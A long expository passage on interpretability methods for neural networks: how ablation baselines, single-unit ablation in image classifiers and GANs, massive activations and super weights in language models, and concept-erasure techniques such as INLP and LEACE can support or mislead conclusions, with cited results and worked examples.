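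Replacing activations with values taken from real inputs can still produce an unrealistic result. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show this with a simple example. Suppose a layer has two units and its natural activations fill a disc of radius r, with (r, 0) and (0, r) on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from its centre. The same can happen with almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes. They also found unnatural activations when they applied three common intervention methods to real networks.

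Li and Janson doubt that distance from natural activations is, by itself, a useful objection to a replacement value. The other units in a layer usually determine a unit's value almost exactly, so changing one unit nearly always creates a combination that the network would never produce. Grant and colleagues agree that some departures are harmless, for example when the next layer's weights cancel the difference. They call a departure "pernicious" when it activates a hidden pathway that the network does not use on natural inputs. The output may then match the researcher's hypothesis for the wrong reason.

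Li and Janson concede that optimal ablation may bring out mechanisms that the network did not previously use for the task. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks, because keeping many spare mechanisms would waste the network's capacity.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models, including GPT-2 small. The pathways were inactive on every test sentence, so the models behaved as before. Switching the pathways off showed which interventions had depended on them. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". Liu and Chen tried to identify the interventions that had succeeded through a planted pathway by measuring their distance from natural activations. The two distance measures used in earlier work scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where guessing would score 0.5. The misleading interventions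 were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the sound ones.

A better test was to rerun the model while holding each later unit within the range it takes in natural runs that give the same output. If the answer changes, the original answer probably depended on a hidden pathway. This test worked well when the pathway pushed single units out of their usual range, but much less reliably when only the combination of their values was unusual.

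Liu and Chen also found that optimisation leads interventions to work through hidden pathways. When they trained an intervention on models with planted pathways that were visible in single units, 81–100% of its successes on the "he" or "she" task came mainly through those pathways. They did not test optimal ablation, which has less freedom because it must use one constant for all inputs. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on later units outside their usual range. The figure was about 30% for one heavily restricted search in Qwen2.5-7B, a newer model, on a task about singular and plural verbs. The danger therefore seems small for ordinary replacements in the older models, though this check would miss pathways whose units all stay within their usual range.

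### How often the choice changes the conclusion

In many experiments, replacing activations with zeros leads to the same conclusion as replacing them with means. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ablated circuits for six tasks in five language models and measured how much each ablation reduced accuracy on each of the six tasks. Across 180 combinations of model, circuit and task, the drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97 for circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks. For circuits of single MLP units, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how they selected the units.

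*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B that matter for school mathematics problems. Performance on those problems fell by 40.6% when zeros replaced the heads' activations and by 36.3% when means did. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the units most important for one type of task. This hurt performance on that type more than on others under zero, mean and counterfactual replacement.

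These experiments remove a small part of the network and measure accuracy, so they detect only damage large enough to change an answer. Li and Janson's loss also reflects small shifts in probability. Tests of a circuit's faithfulness replace most of the network at once, so the effects of spoofing probably accumulate. The replacement value therefore probably matters most for small effects and for claims that a circuit is sufficient by itself.

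Zero and mean ablation take little enough compute to run side by side, and differences between their results are informative. If a behaviour persists under mean ablation but fails under zero ablation, it did not depend on the component's activation varying from one input to the next. Either it depended on the constant part of that activation, or the zeros disrupted the later layers by giving them abnormal input.

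## What do single units turn out to do when they are switched off?

Many units in image classifiers seem to specialise, with one active mainly for images of beds and another for images of waterfalls. If a network represents beds with only a handful of units, the representation is local, and switching off those units should destroy it. If many units contribute and each also helps to represent many other things, the representation is distributed, and switching off one unit should have little effect. In 2018 several groups tested these predictions on image networks, and their results at first seemed to conflict.

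### Class selectivity and importance

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, tested whether the units that respond most to a single class are also the ones the network needs most. They used a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer network for ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). For each unit they computed the average activation for every class, and from these averages a selectivity index:

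selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the highest class average and μ_rest is the average over all the other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

The index measures selectivity for classes, which differs from selectivity for features. Six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes are animals. A unit with an activation of 1 for every animal and 0 for every vehicle detects animals perfectly, but its index is only 0.29 because μ_max = 1 and μ_rest = 5/9. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to features.

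They then set each unit to zero and measured how much the loss rose on test images. They chose zero because replacing units with their mean activation did more damage in their CIFAR-10 networks, probably because many ReLU units output zero on most images, which makes the mean an unusual value for them. Li and Janson later found the opposite in GPT-2 small, where zeros did more damage than means.

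In the digit network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, close to zero. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues concluded that researchers may mislead themselves when they explain a network through its most selective units, or through the images that most excite single units.

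Morcos and colleagues also connected reliance on single units with poor generalisation. A large network can memorise images whose labels have been shuffled at random, but this doesn't help it classify new images. They trained networks on data with different proportions of shuffled labels, then switched off more and more units in random order, which is called cumulative ablation. The networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner. The proposed explanation is that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so random ablation is more likely to remove a unit the network is using.

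The same pattern appeared without shuffled labels. Among 200 networks trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. In a separate set of 192 networks with varied training settings, robustness to ablation correlated with accuracy on new images (correlation 0.914). Networks that generalised better therefore seemed to have more distributed representations.

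### Damage to particular classes

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied that overall accuracy does not show most of what a unit does. One of their networks was AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, trained to recognise 365 types of place. When they switched off a unit that responds to beds, overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Overall accuracy is an average over 365 classes, so a 23-point loss in one class lowers it by only 0.06 points.

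For more than half of the units in the same layer, removing the unit lowered the accuracy of at least one class by over 10 points. Zhou and colleagues agreed with Morcos and colleagues that selective units matter little to overall accuracy, but found that a unit's selectivity predicted fairly well the largest effect its removal had on any single class.

That measure needs a control because each class had only 200 test images, and the largest of 365 drops will usually be above zero even if a removal only changes a few answers at random. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on random directions. They applied a random rotation to the layer's activations, set one coordinate to zero, and rotated back. Removing units caused larger drops in single classes than removing random directions did, both in AlexNet and in a newer network, ResNet18. If the information were spread evenly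 over the layer regardless of units, the two kinds of removal should have done about the same damage.

Removing several units at once had a much stronger effect. Zhou and colleagues chose units one after another by how much removing them hurt accuracy on a given class. Removing five of these units lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing the same number of random units made almost no difference.

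Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, ran a similar test on VGG-16, another classifier of places. They ranked the units on training images and measured the loss of accuracy on separate images, so they could not have picked units whose removal happened to hurt accuracy on the test images. The table shows the result for ski resorts, and its middle column gives the accuracy at telling them from other places.

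| Units left on in the last convolutional layer | Ski resort or not | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 0.27% |

The results were similar for other classes. Removing the 20 units most important to a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while removing all the other units reduced it by only 3.6 points.

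The four units most important for recognizing ski resorts respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The network therefore has units for things found at ski resorts, which also help with other scenes, rather than a single ski resort unit. Bau and colleagues found that the units that best matched human concepts were important to many classes. This helps explain why class selectivity was such a poor guide, since a unit can be highly specific to snow without being specific to any one type of place.

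Training also affects how local a representation is. When Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet with dropout on its last convolutional layer, removing single units from that layer did much less damage to single classes, and fewer units matched a human concept. Removing units from the layer below did more damage than before, as if the specialised units had moved down a layer.

### Removing units cumulatively

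Removing one unit at a time can make every unit look unimportant if other units carry the same information. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) therefore ranked units and removed them in order, from the bottom or the top, without restoring those already removed. One of their rankings used mutual information, which measures how much knowing a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class. They trained small networks without convolutional layers on digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, and averaged each result over 35 or 50 networks.

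When they ranked all the units of a digit network together, removing the least informative units did more damage than removing random ones. This agreed with Morcos and colleagues. When they ranked each layer separately, the result reversed: removing informative or selective units generally did the most damage. Amjad and colleagues explain the reversal as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined. A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen:

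| Unit | Layer | Information about the class | Accuracy lost if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 8 points |
| B | 1 | 0.2 | 10 points |
| C | 2 | 0.5 | 1 point |
| D | 2 | 0.6 | 2 points |

Within each layer, the more informative unit matters more, but the two least informative units across both layers matter most. Real networks resemble this because units in the first layer detect general patterns that are weak evidence of the class by themselves, but every later layer depends on them. Units in later layers are more informative, and many duplicate one another.

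This cannot be the whole explanation, because Morcos and colleagues also looked at layers separately and found no positive relationship in their convolutional networks. Those networks used batch normalisation, a training method that rescales each unit's activations. Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship when they trained their own networks with it. The two groups also removed units differently, one at a time or cumulatively. So how useful selectivity is as a guide seems to depend on the kind of network and the kind of ablation.

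Cumulative ablation also showed how much spare capacity some layers have. The last hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network has 500 units, and 100 of them were enough for full accuracy. Amjad and colleagues had to remove about the 250 highest-ranked units before the network could no longer classify anything.

Even within one layer, ranking units by how much information each carries fails to predict the effect of removing them when units work in combination. Suppose that two units are each active half the time, independently, and the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of them is active. Each unit carries no information about the answer and would rank last, but setting either one to zero reduces accuracy from 100% to 50%. Two identical units, by contrast, may each carry all the information and rank first, while removing either one changes nothing because the next layer can use the other.

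### Whether networks need selective units

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, pointed out a limit that all these experiments share. Ablation removes a unit from a network that trained with the unit present. The result cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. They therefore changed the training objective:

loss = classification loss − α × (average selectivity)

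A negative α penalises class selectivity and a positive α rewards it. Selectivity is averaged over the units in each layer and then over the layers, excluding the output layer, whose units have to be selective.

ResNet18 normally reached 51.57% accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with an average selectivity of 0.35. Penalizing selectivity with α = −1 lowered it to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.60%. With α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. In ResNet20, trained on CIFAR-10, Leavitt and Morcos could reduce selectivity by a factor of about 20 while losing roughly 2 percentage points of accuracy. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest positive α they tried, and at α = 5 ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%.

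A network might satisfy the penalty by moving selectivity out of single units and into directions that combine several units. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the most selective weighted sum of units. Stronger penalties generally lowered this maximum selectivity too, so the selectivity had not simply moved. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed. This makes sense because the output layer computes its class scores from weighted sums, so class information must be available in that form by the end.

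These results show that a network can classify images well with little class selectivity in its units, but an ordinary network may still use the selective units it has. AlexNet's bed unit helped the network recognise bedrooms, even if another network could have done so without one. The penalty applied to selectivity for classes, so the retrained networks may still have contained units selective for features such as fur or wheels.

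The position paper *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) uses single-unit studies as an example of researchers relying on intuition before they have enough evidence. A striking picture of what excites a unit can tempt them to assume that the unit handles a distinct part of the task. Ablation can test that assumption if they measure performance on that part as well as the overall score.

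### Trees, windows and artifacts

Units in image generators are easier to study this way because the effect of removing them is visible in the image. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, learns to turn a list of random numbers into a realistic image by training against a second network that tries to tell its images from real photographs. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied GANs that each generate one type of scene, such as churches or bedrooms. They used a separate model to label the objects in the generated images, then looked for units whose activation maps overlapped with one type of object.

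To test whether these units cause the object to appear, Bau and colleagues switched units off in their 2020 study. They took a GAN that draws churches and set to zero the 20 units, out of 512 in one layer, that best matched trees. The number of tree pixels fell by 53.3% over 10,000 images. The buildings stayed the same, and where trees had hidden part of a building, the network now drew walls and windows.

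This is good evidence that a small group of 20 units contributes specifically to trees. But nearly half of the tree pixels remained, so the network can also draw trees without these units, and part of its representation of trees lies elsewhere in the network.

The hidden walls are harder to interpret. Bau and colleagues think the network had already represented details of the building behind the tree, and that removing the tree revealed them. But the later layers run after the removal, so they might have generated a plausible wall to fill the gap. One test would be whether the layer's activations predict the details of the wall before anyone removes the tree.

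Some units made the pictures worse. In the 2018 study, Bau and colleagues looked at the ten images that activated each unit most strongly and, in about ten minutes, marked 20 units whose images showed visible errors, or artifacts. They then generated 10,000 images on which these units were highly active and compared three versions. The Fréchet inception distance measures how far a set of generated images is from real photographs, so lower is better. The last column shows how often people judged the altered image more realistic than the original.

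| Version | Fréchet inception distance | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 43.16 | – |
| 20 artifact units off | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units off | 43.17 | 49.9% |

The random units control for the number of units switched off, and they show that removing just any 20 units would not have improved the images. They do not control for how active the units were. Since the images had been chosen for high activity in the artifact units, removing those units probably changed the activations more than removing random ones did. But a larger change would not by itself make the images more realistic, so it seems safe to conclude that the artifact units contribute to the errors. The experiment also shows that a unit can have a large effect on the output without being useful.

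Some objects were harder to remove than others. Bau and colleagues could erase most of the people, curtains or windows from conference rooms by switching off 20 units chosen for their effect on the object being removed. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were also hard to remove from bedrooms. In some scenes they shrank or became fewer, and in others the network replaced them with similar objects such as paintings.

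Bau and colleagues suggest that the difficulty depends on whether the network has learned that an object is optional. Conference rooms nearly always contain chairs, and bedrooms nearly always have windows, so the network may treat these objects as compulsory. Another explanation is that the bedroom network uses more than 20 units to draw windows. The scenes came from separately trained networks, which may not all use the same number of units for windows. Removing larger groups of units would help to distinguish the two explanations. If removing 60 units eliminated windows from bedrooms but left the rest of the room intact, the original difficulty would more likely be due to the number of units involved than to a learned rule that bedrooms must have windows.

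### Units whose loss is catastrophic

Most single units in image classifiers turned out to matter little to overall accuracy, but language models contain some exceptions. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few numbers in the residual stream are far larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest is about 2,600 and the median is 0.2. These massive activations occur in only two dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

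Sun and colleagues changed four of them in the layer where they first appear and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse. A perplexity of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 5 equally likely tokens.

| Change to LLaMA2-7B | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy on five tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Four massive activations set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
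| The same four set to their means | 5.47 | 68.94% |

Setting four activations of median size to zero did no harm, but this is a weak comparison because removing a value of 0.2 changes the stream far less than removing a value of 2,600. Replacing the large activations with their means is a better test, and it leaves the model almost exactly as good as before. The model therefore needs these activations to be large but does not need them to vary.

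Massive activations therefore act as constants. They draw the attention of later layers to the tokens where they occur, which adds a nearly fixed amount to the output of the attention heads. When Sun and colleagues gave models an explicit way to learn such constants in their attention layers, the models did not develop massive activations. Switching off only these four activations destroys almost every ability the model has, but they do not represent any property of the text.

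Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that removing a single weight could raise a model's perplexity about a thousandfold and reduce its accuracy to the level of guessing. These "super weights" produce extremely large activations.

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for critical units in 21 language models with up to 72 billion weights. They added noise to the input 100 times and ranked the units by how much their activations changed. Then they set units to zero, starting at the top of the ranking, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. Three units were enough in Gemma-7B, where perplexity rose from about 10 to 6 × 10²¹. In a 32-billion-weight model from the DeepSeek-R1 family, it took 28. These unit counts are upper limits, because the search follows the ranking and a smaller group further down might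 also be enough.

The collapse was often sudden. When Qin and colleagues asked a 70-billion-weight model for the capital of France, it gave "Paris" a probability of 74% with one critical unit off and 46% with two off. With all three off, the probability was 0.0005%, and 30,697 other tokens ranked higher. Testing only the first unit would have given little reason to think it critical.

Removing these three units ruins the model's predictions on ordinary text of every kind, so we can't conclude that they store the capital of France. Similarly, disabling certain transistors in the Atari processor stopped all three games. Qin and colleagues argue that their critical units are more than unusually large activations. But their method sets the units to zero, so these units may also supply constants, as the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B do.

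Models differ widely in how fragile they are. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) studied models that take both images and text, and found that switching off five units was enough to make LLaVA-1.5-7B produce only an end-of-text marker, while InstructBLIP, a model of similar size, withstood the loss of over a thousand. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that setting massive activations to zero likewise ruins some language models and barely affects others, with no clear way to tell in advance which will fail.

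Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, removed weights at the positions Yu and colleagues had identified. Perplexity rose enormously in all five models tested this way, from 9.59 to 42,024 in OLMo-7B. That model's accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, so a multiple-choice test can miss most of the damage. Removing the largest weights in five other models had no measurable effect. Those models may have no super weights, or their super weights may not be their largest weights.

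Subramanian and colleagues also tried to improve OLMo-1B, a smaller model, by training only its largest weights. Accuracy on the science questions fell from 60.65% to about 25%, the level of guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same type of matrix instead raised accuracy to 64.18%. The weights whose removal does the most damage were therefore a poor choice for further training.

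## Can a concept be erased from a layer completely?

Switching off single units rarely removes a concept from a network, because many units usually carry it together. Researchers who want to remove a concept such as gender or part of speech therefore change a layer's activations as a whole, which is called concept erasure. Complete erasure would mean that no method could read the concept from the layer. The best-understood methods guarantee only that no linear classifier can read it. The concept may survive in a form that linear classifiers miss, and the network's later layers may still use it because they are not linear.

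### Deleting one direction

The simplest method is to train a linear probe for the concept and ablate its direction w:

h′ = h − (h·w)w

The original probe then gives the same answer for every input. If the network does worse at its task, it is tempting to conclude that it needed the concept. If it does as well as before, it is tempting to conclude that it did not. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, uses a two-unit example to show that neither conclusion follows. Let y be the concept, with a value of 0 or 1, and suppose that the layer stores it twice:

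h = (y, y)

Suppose two units in a layer each hold the concept's value, y. If a probe reads only the first unit, its direction is w = (1, 0), and deleting that direction changes the layer's activations from (y, y) to (0, y). A new probe can still read y perfectly from the second unit. The effect on the network depends on which copy the later layers use. If they use the first, the task fails even though y is still in the layer, while if they use the second, nothing changes, even if the network depends on y entirely.

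A single direction can still have a large effect on behaviour. For example, researchers found in 2024 that refusal in chat models depends largely on one direction.

### Repeating the deletion

One remedy is to keep removing directions until new probes fail. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced this method as iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. It trains a linear classifier, deletes the directions the classifier uses, and repeats this on what remains until a new classifier does no better than guessing. (A classifier's nullspace is the set of activations that its weights map to zero.) In the example, the first round leaves (0, y) and the second leaves (0, 0), so erasure takes two rounds. One round would have been enough if the first probe had given both units equal weight, so the number of rounds depends partly on which probes the training finds.

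Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words. They took the 7,500 words most associated with men and the 7,500 most associated with women. A linear classifier separated the two groups with 100% accuracy before erasure and 49.3% after 35 rounds. A small neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0% after erasure.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test which properties a language model relies on. They erased a grammatical property from the last layer of BERT, a model trained to fill in hidden words, and measured how often it still predicted the right word. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions. In this version of the test, BERT could see the words it had to predict, so its accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

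| Property erased | Probe accuracy before | Directions removed, of 768 | Word accuracy after erasure | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
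| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could easily detect phrase boundaries, but erasing this information did not hurt BERT's performance. BERT may have used it in earlier layers and no longer needed it by the last one. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of erasure (0.085).

The result for grammatical relations is weak evidence, because removing 738 random directions lowered accuracy nearly as much. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words from BERT, both removals left accuracy at 4.67%. The result for 12 parts of speech is much stronger evidence, and the pattern of errors supports it. With the words hidden, erasing part of speech lowered accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82.3% to 16.6%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. English has few determiners, so knowing that a hidden word is a determiner leaves few possibilities.

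They also checked whether INLP had removed more than the intended property by giving the property's correct value back to the model and retraining its final step. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had probably removed other information too.

### Erasing a concept in one step

A concept is linearly erased when no linear classifier can predict it better than a constant guess. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) showed in *LEACE* that this happens if and only if the average activation is the same for every class. A linear classifier's average score for a class depends only on that class's average activation, so when these averages are equal, the scores vary only within each class. The usual training losses are convex, so this variation cannot lower the expected loss, and a constant score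 does at least as well as any other. If the averages differ, some linear classifier can use the difference to beat a constant guess.

In the example, the class averages are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the overall average μ is (½, ½). The difference between the classes lies along w = (1, 1)/√2, so it is enough to delete this direction, measured from the average:

h′ = h − ((h − μ)·w)w

Both activations become (½, ½), so one step erases y completely. Without μ in the formula, both would become (0, 0). This would also erase y, but the average squared change to the activations would be 1 instead of ½.

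The same approach works on real data. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one well-chosen projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the similarities between other words less. So the number of rounds INLP takes is a poor measure of how many directions a concept occupies.

Many linear changes would make the class averages equal. Belrose and colleagues derived the one that alters the activations least, and named it LEACE, for least-squares concept erasure:

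r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions and are uncorrelated. P keeps only the part that varies with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The result is then subtracted from h. For a concept with two classes, the formula reduces to

r(h) = h − c(h)d, where c(h) = dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / dᵀΣ⁻¹d

Here d is the difference between the class averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The coefficient c(h) is proportional to the best linear estimate of the concept from h, minus its average. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that LEACE is the same as deleting one direction if the activations have an average of zero and equal variance in every direction.

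The rescaling matters when a layer also encodes an unrelated property. Let the second unit include such a property, u, which is +½ or −½ with equal chance, so that h = (y, y + u). Suppose the first INLP probe again reads the first unit. After that unit is deleted, a probe can still guess y correctly from the second unit 75% of the time, so the next round deletes the second unit too and destroys u. LEACE estimates y from the first unit, which contains only y, and subtracts the estimate from both units, which leaves u in the second.

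| Method | Activation afterwards | Average squared change | Distance between the two values of u |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 1.25 | 0 |
| Deleting (1, 1)/√2 about the mean | (½ − u/2, ½ + u/2) | 0.625 | 0.71 |
| LEACE | (½, ½ + u) | 0.5 | 1 |

All three methods remove y, but only LEACE leaves u at full strength. Erasure is guaranteed only on the data used to compute the averages and covariances, so it is approximate on new data.

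Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, erasing 18 parts of speech from one layer at a time. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict part of speech slightly better than by guessing. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, whereas LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. The choice of eraser would therefore have changed a researcher's conclusions about where BERT uses part of speech.

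They also erased part of speech from every layer of several language models. Each erasure changes the activations that later layers receive, so they fitted the erasers in order, starting with the first layer. LLaMA-7B's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. An older method that does not correct for correlations between features raised the loss to 3.24, which would have greatly exaggerated the importance of part of speech.

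The rise in loss after erasure with LEACE may overstate how much some models rely on the erased concept. Pythia-12B's loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 that a predictor would get using only token frequencies. Missing information alone need not make a model worse than that, since it could fall back on these frequencies. Some of the damage probably came from later layers misreading the altered activations, which Li and Janson call spoofing.

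### Training a new probe after the deletion

Jiang tested how often deleting a probe's direction removes a concept. The networks had four layers and came in five designs, including transformers and Mamba, which updates a running state instead of using attention. They learned three tasks: tracking whether a string contains an odd number of 1s so far (parity), the combined result of a series of reorderings of three objects, and how deeply brackets are nested. After deleting the probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered activations of the same layer.

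The new probes were about as accurate as the old ones. In a transformer's first layer, accuracy on bracket depth was 1.000 before and after the deletion. In Mamba's last layer, accuracy on parity was 0.987 before and 0.988 after. In 58 of 60 trained networks, probe accuracy stayed within 0.02 of its original value. For concepts with more than two classes, a probe uses several directions, and deleting all of them at once did not prevent new probes from recovering the concept either.

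Ablation results that looked informative were therefore hard to interpret. On the bracket task, deleting one direction reduced the transformer's accuracy by nearly a third, although the depth remained fully readable. On the other two tasks, it reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%, which might suggest that the networks did not use the information.

Jiang then used INLP to delete directions repeatedly, up to 100 of the layer's 128, and measured the share of above-chance accuracy that each network lost. In nine of the ten combinations of network design and task for parity and reordering, the networks relied on the information the probes had decoded. Their average loss was between 0.78 and 0.98, compared with at most 0.04 when random subspaces of the same size were deleted.

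The tenth combination, Mamba on parity, lost only 0.46 on average, and the loss varied widely. In one of these networks, a new probe did no better than guessing after 23 deletions, yet the network still solved the task. It may have encoded parity nonlinearly, or it may not have used the value stored at that layer.

Jiang also fine-tuned two pretrained language models on parity and used INLP to delete up to 256 of 768 directions. Pythia-160M, a transformer, lost 0.71 of its above-chance accuracy, and Mamba-130M lost 0.89. Deleting random subspaces of the same size removed only 0.024 and 0.013. The erasure was incomplete, since new probes still averaged 0.538 accuracy in Pythia and 0.635 in Mamba, where chance is 0.5. Across both models and both the parity and bracket tasks, probe accuracy fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs. The evidence from brackets is weaker because random deletion removed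 0.42 of Pythia's above-chance accuracy, compared with 0.92 for INLP.

Jiang regards the losses as lower bounds on the loss from complete erasure, but INLP may inflate them. Parity has two classes, so by Belrose and colleagues' theorem, removing one suitable direction is enough to prevent any linear probe from detecting parity on the fitting data. Deleting as many as 256 probe directions could also remove other useful information that correlates with parity, and random subspaces do not control for this. Repeating the experiment with LEACE would show how much of the loss remains after a minimal change. If little remained, however, later layers might have rebuilt parity from what LEACE left behind.

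A probe's direction can also be a poor target because the activations hardly vary along it. This happens when researchers standardise the activations before training the probe, which can give large weights to units that barely change. In Mamba-130M, the activations varied no more along the parity direction than along a random one. Deleting the parity direction lowered accuracy by only 0.02%, but that isn't evidence either way about whether the model uses parity.

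Jiang compared the layer where a probe was most accurate with the layer where deleting the probe's direction did the most harm. The table shows the results for brackets, with layers numbered from 0 and losses given as a percentage of above-chance accuracy.

| Model | Layer with the best probe | Loss there | Layer with the largest loss | Loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 18.6% | 7 | 30.2% |
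| Pythia-410M | 22 | 3.8% | 9 | 21.2% |
| Mamba-130M | 23 | 0.7% | 19 | 46.3% |

In all three models, deletion did the most damage several layers before the layer where the probe worked best. The largest losses varied by about 20 percentage points between training runs, so their exact sizes mean little. On parity, these two layers were the same in Pythia-160M, and deletion had no clear effect at any layer of Mamba-130M. These experiments deleted single directions, so by Jiang's argument they measure how sensitive a layer is to losing one direction, not whether the model needs the concept there. They do show that the layer where a concept is easiest to read can be a bad place to look for its effects.

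### Concepts that occur together

A linear eraser removes whatever predicts the concept, including features that only tend to accompany it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe may use such features even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. This happens because the extra features can increase the margin, which is the distance between the classes and the boundary that separates them.

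Kumar and colleagues tested the effects of erasing a concept on classifiers that had no reason to use it. One task was to decide whether a sentence contradicts another. Contradictions often contain words such as "no" and "never", so a classifier might rely on negation. To prevent this, they trained it only on examples that all contained negation or all lacked it. Erasing negation should then have made no difference. But INLP eventually reduced the classifier to guessing whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for erasure. On two tasks with Twitter messages, accuracy fell below 60%. Amnesic probing would have led to the false conclusion that these classifiers used the erased concepts.

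Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. In an artificial task, a classifier had to detect number words, and sentences with number words were usually longer. When accuracy began to fall, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, a larger shift than before the erasure. INLP had mixed the two features and made the classifier depend on length.

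Kumar and colleagues expect other probe-based methods to fail in similar ways. LEACE does not train a probe, but the class averages it uses also reflect correlations. Suppose h = (y, t), where t is the right answer to the task, and the network answers "yes" exactly when the second unit is above ½. Let y and t each be 1 half the time and agree on 90% of inputs. LEACE sets the first unit to ½ and changes the second to t − 0.8(y − ½).

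| y | t | Share of inputs | Second unit after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 45% | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0 | 45% | 0.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 5% | −0.4 |

The second unit now averages 0.5 whether y is 0 or 1, as the theorem requires. The network's answers are still right, but for 90% of inputs the distance from the threshold has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.1. A little noise would cause mistakes, and a researcher might conclude that the network had used y. The concept is also still present, since among inputs with t = 1, the second unit is 0.6 if y is 1 and 1.4 if y is 0.

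He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that this conflict is unavoidable. Suppose an eraser makes the average activation independent of y among inputs with the same t. Call the two remaining averages m₁ and m₀, for t = 1 and t = 0. The overall averages for y = 1 and y = 0 then differ by

β(m₁ − m₀)

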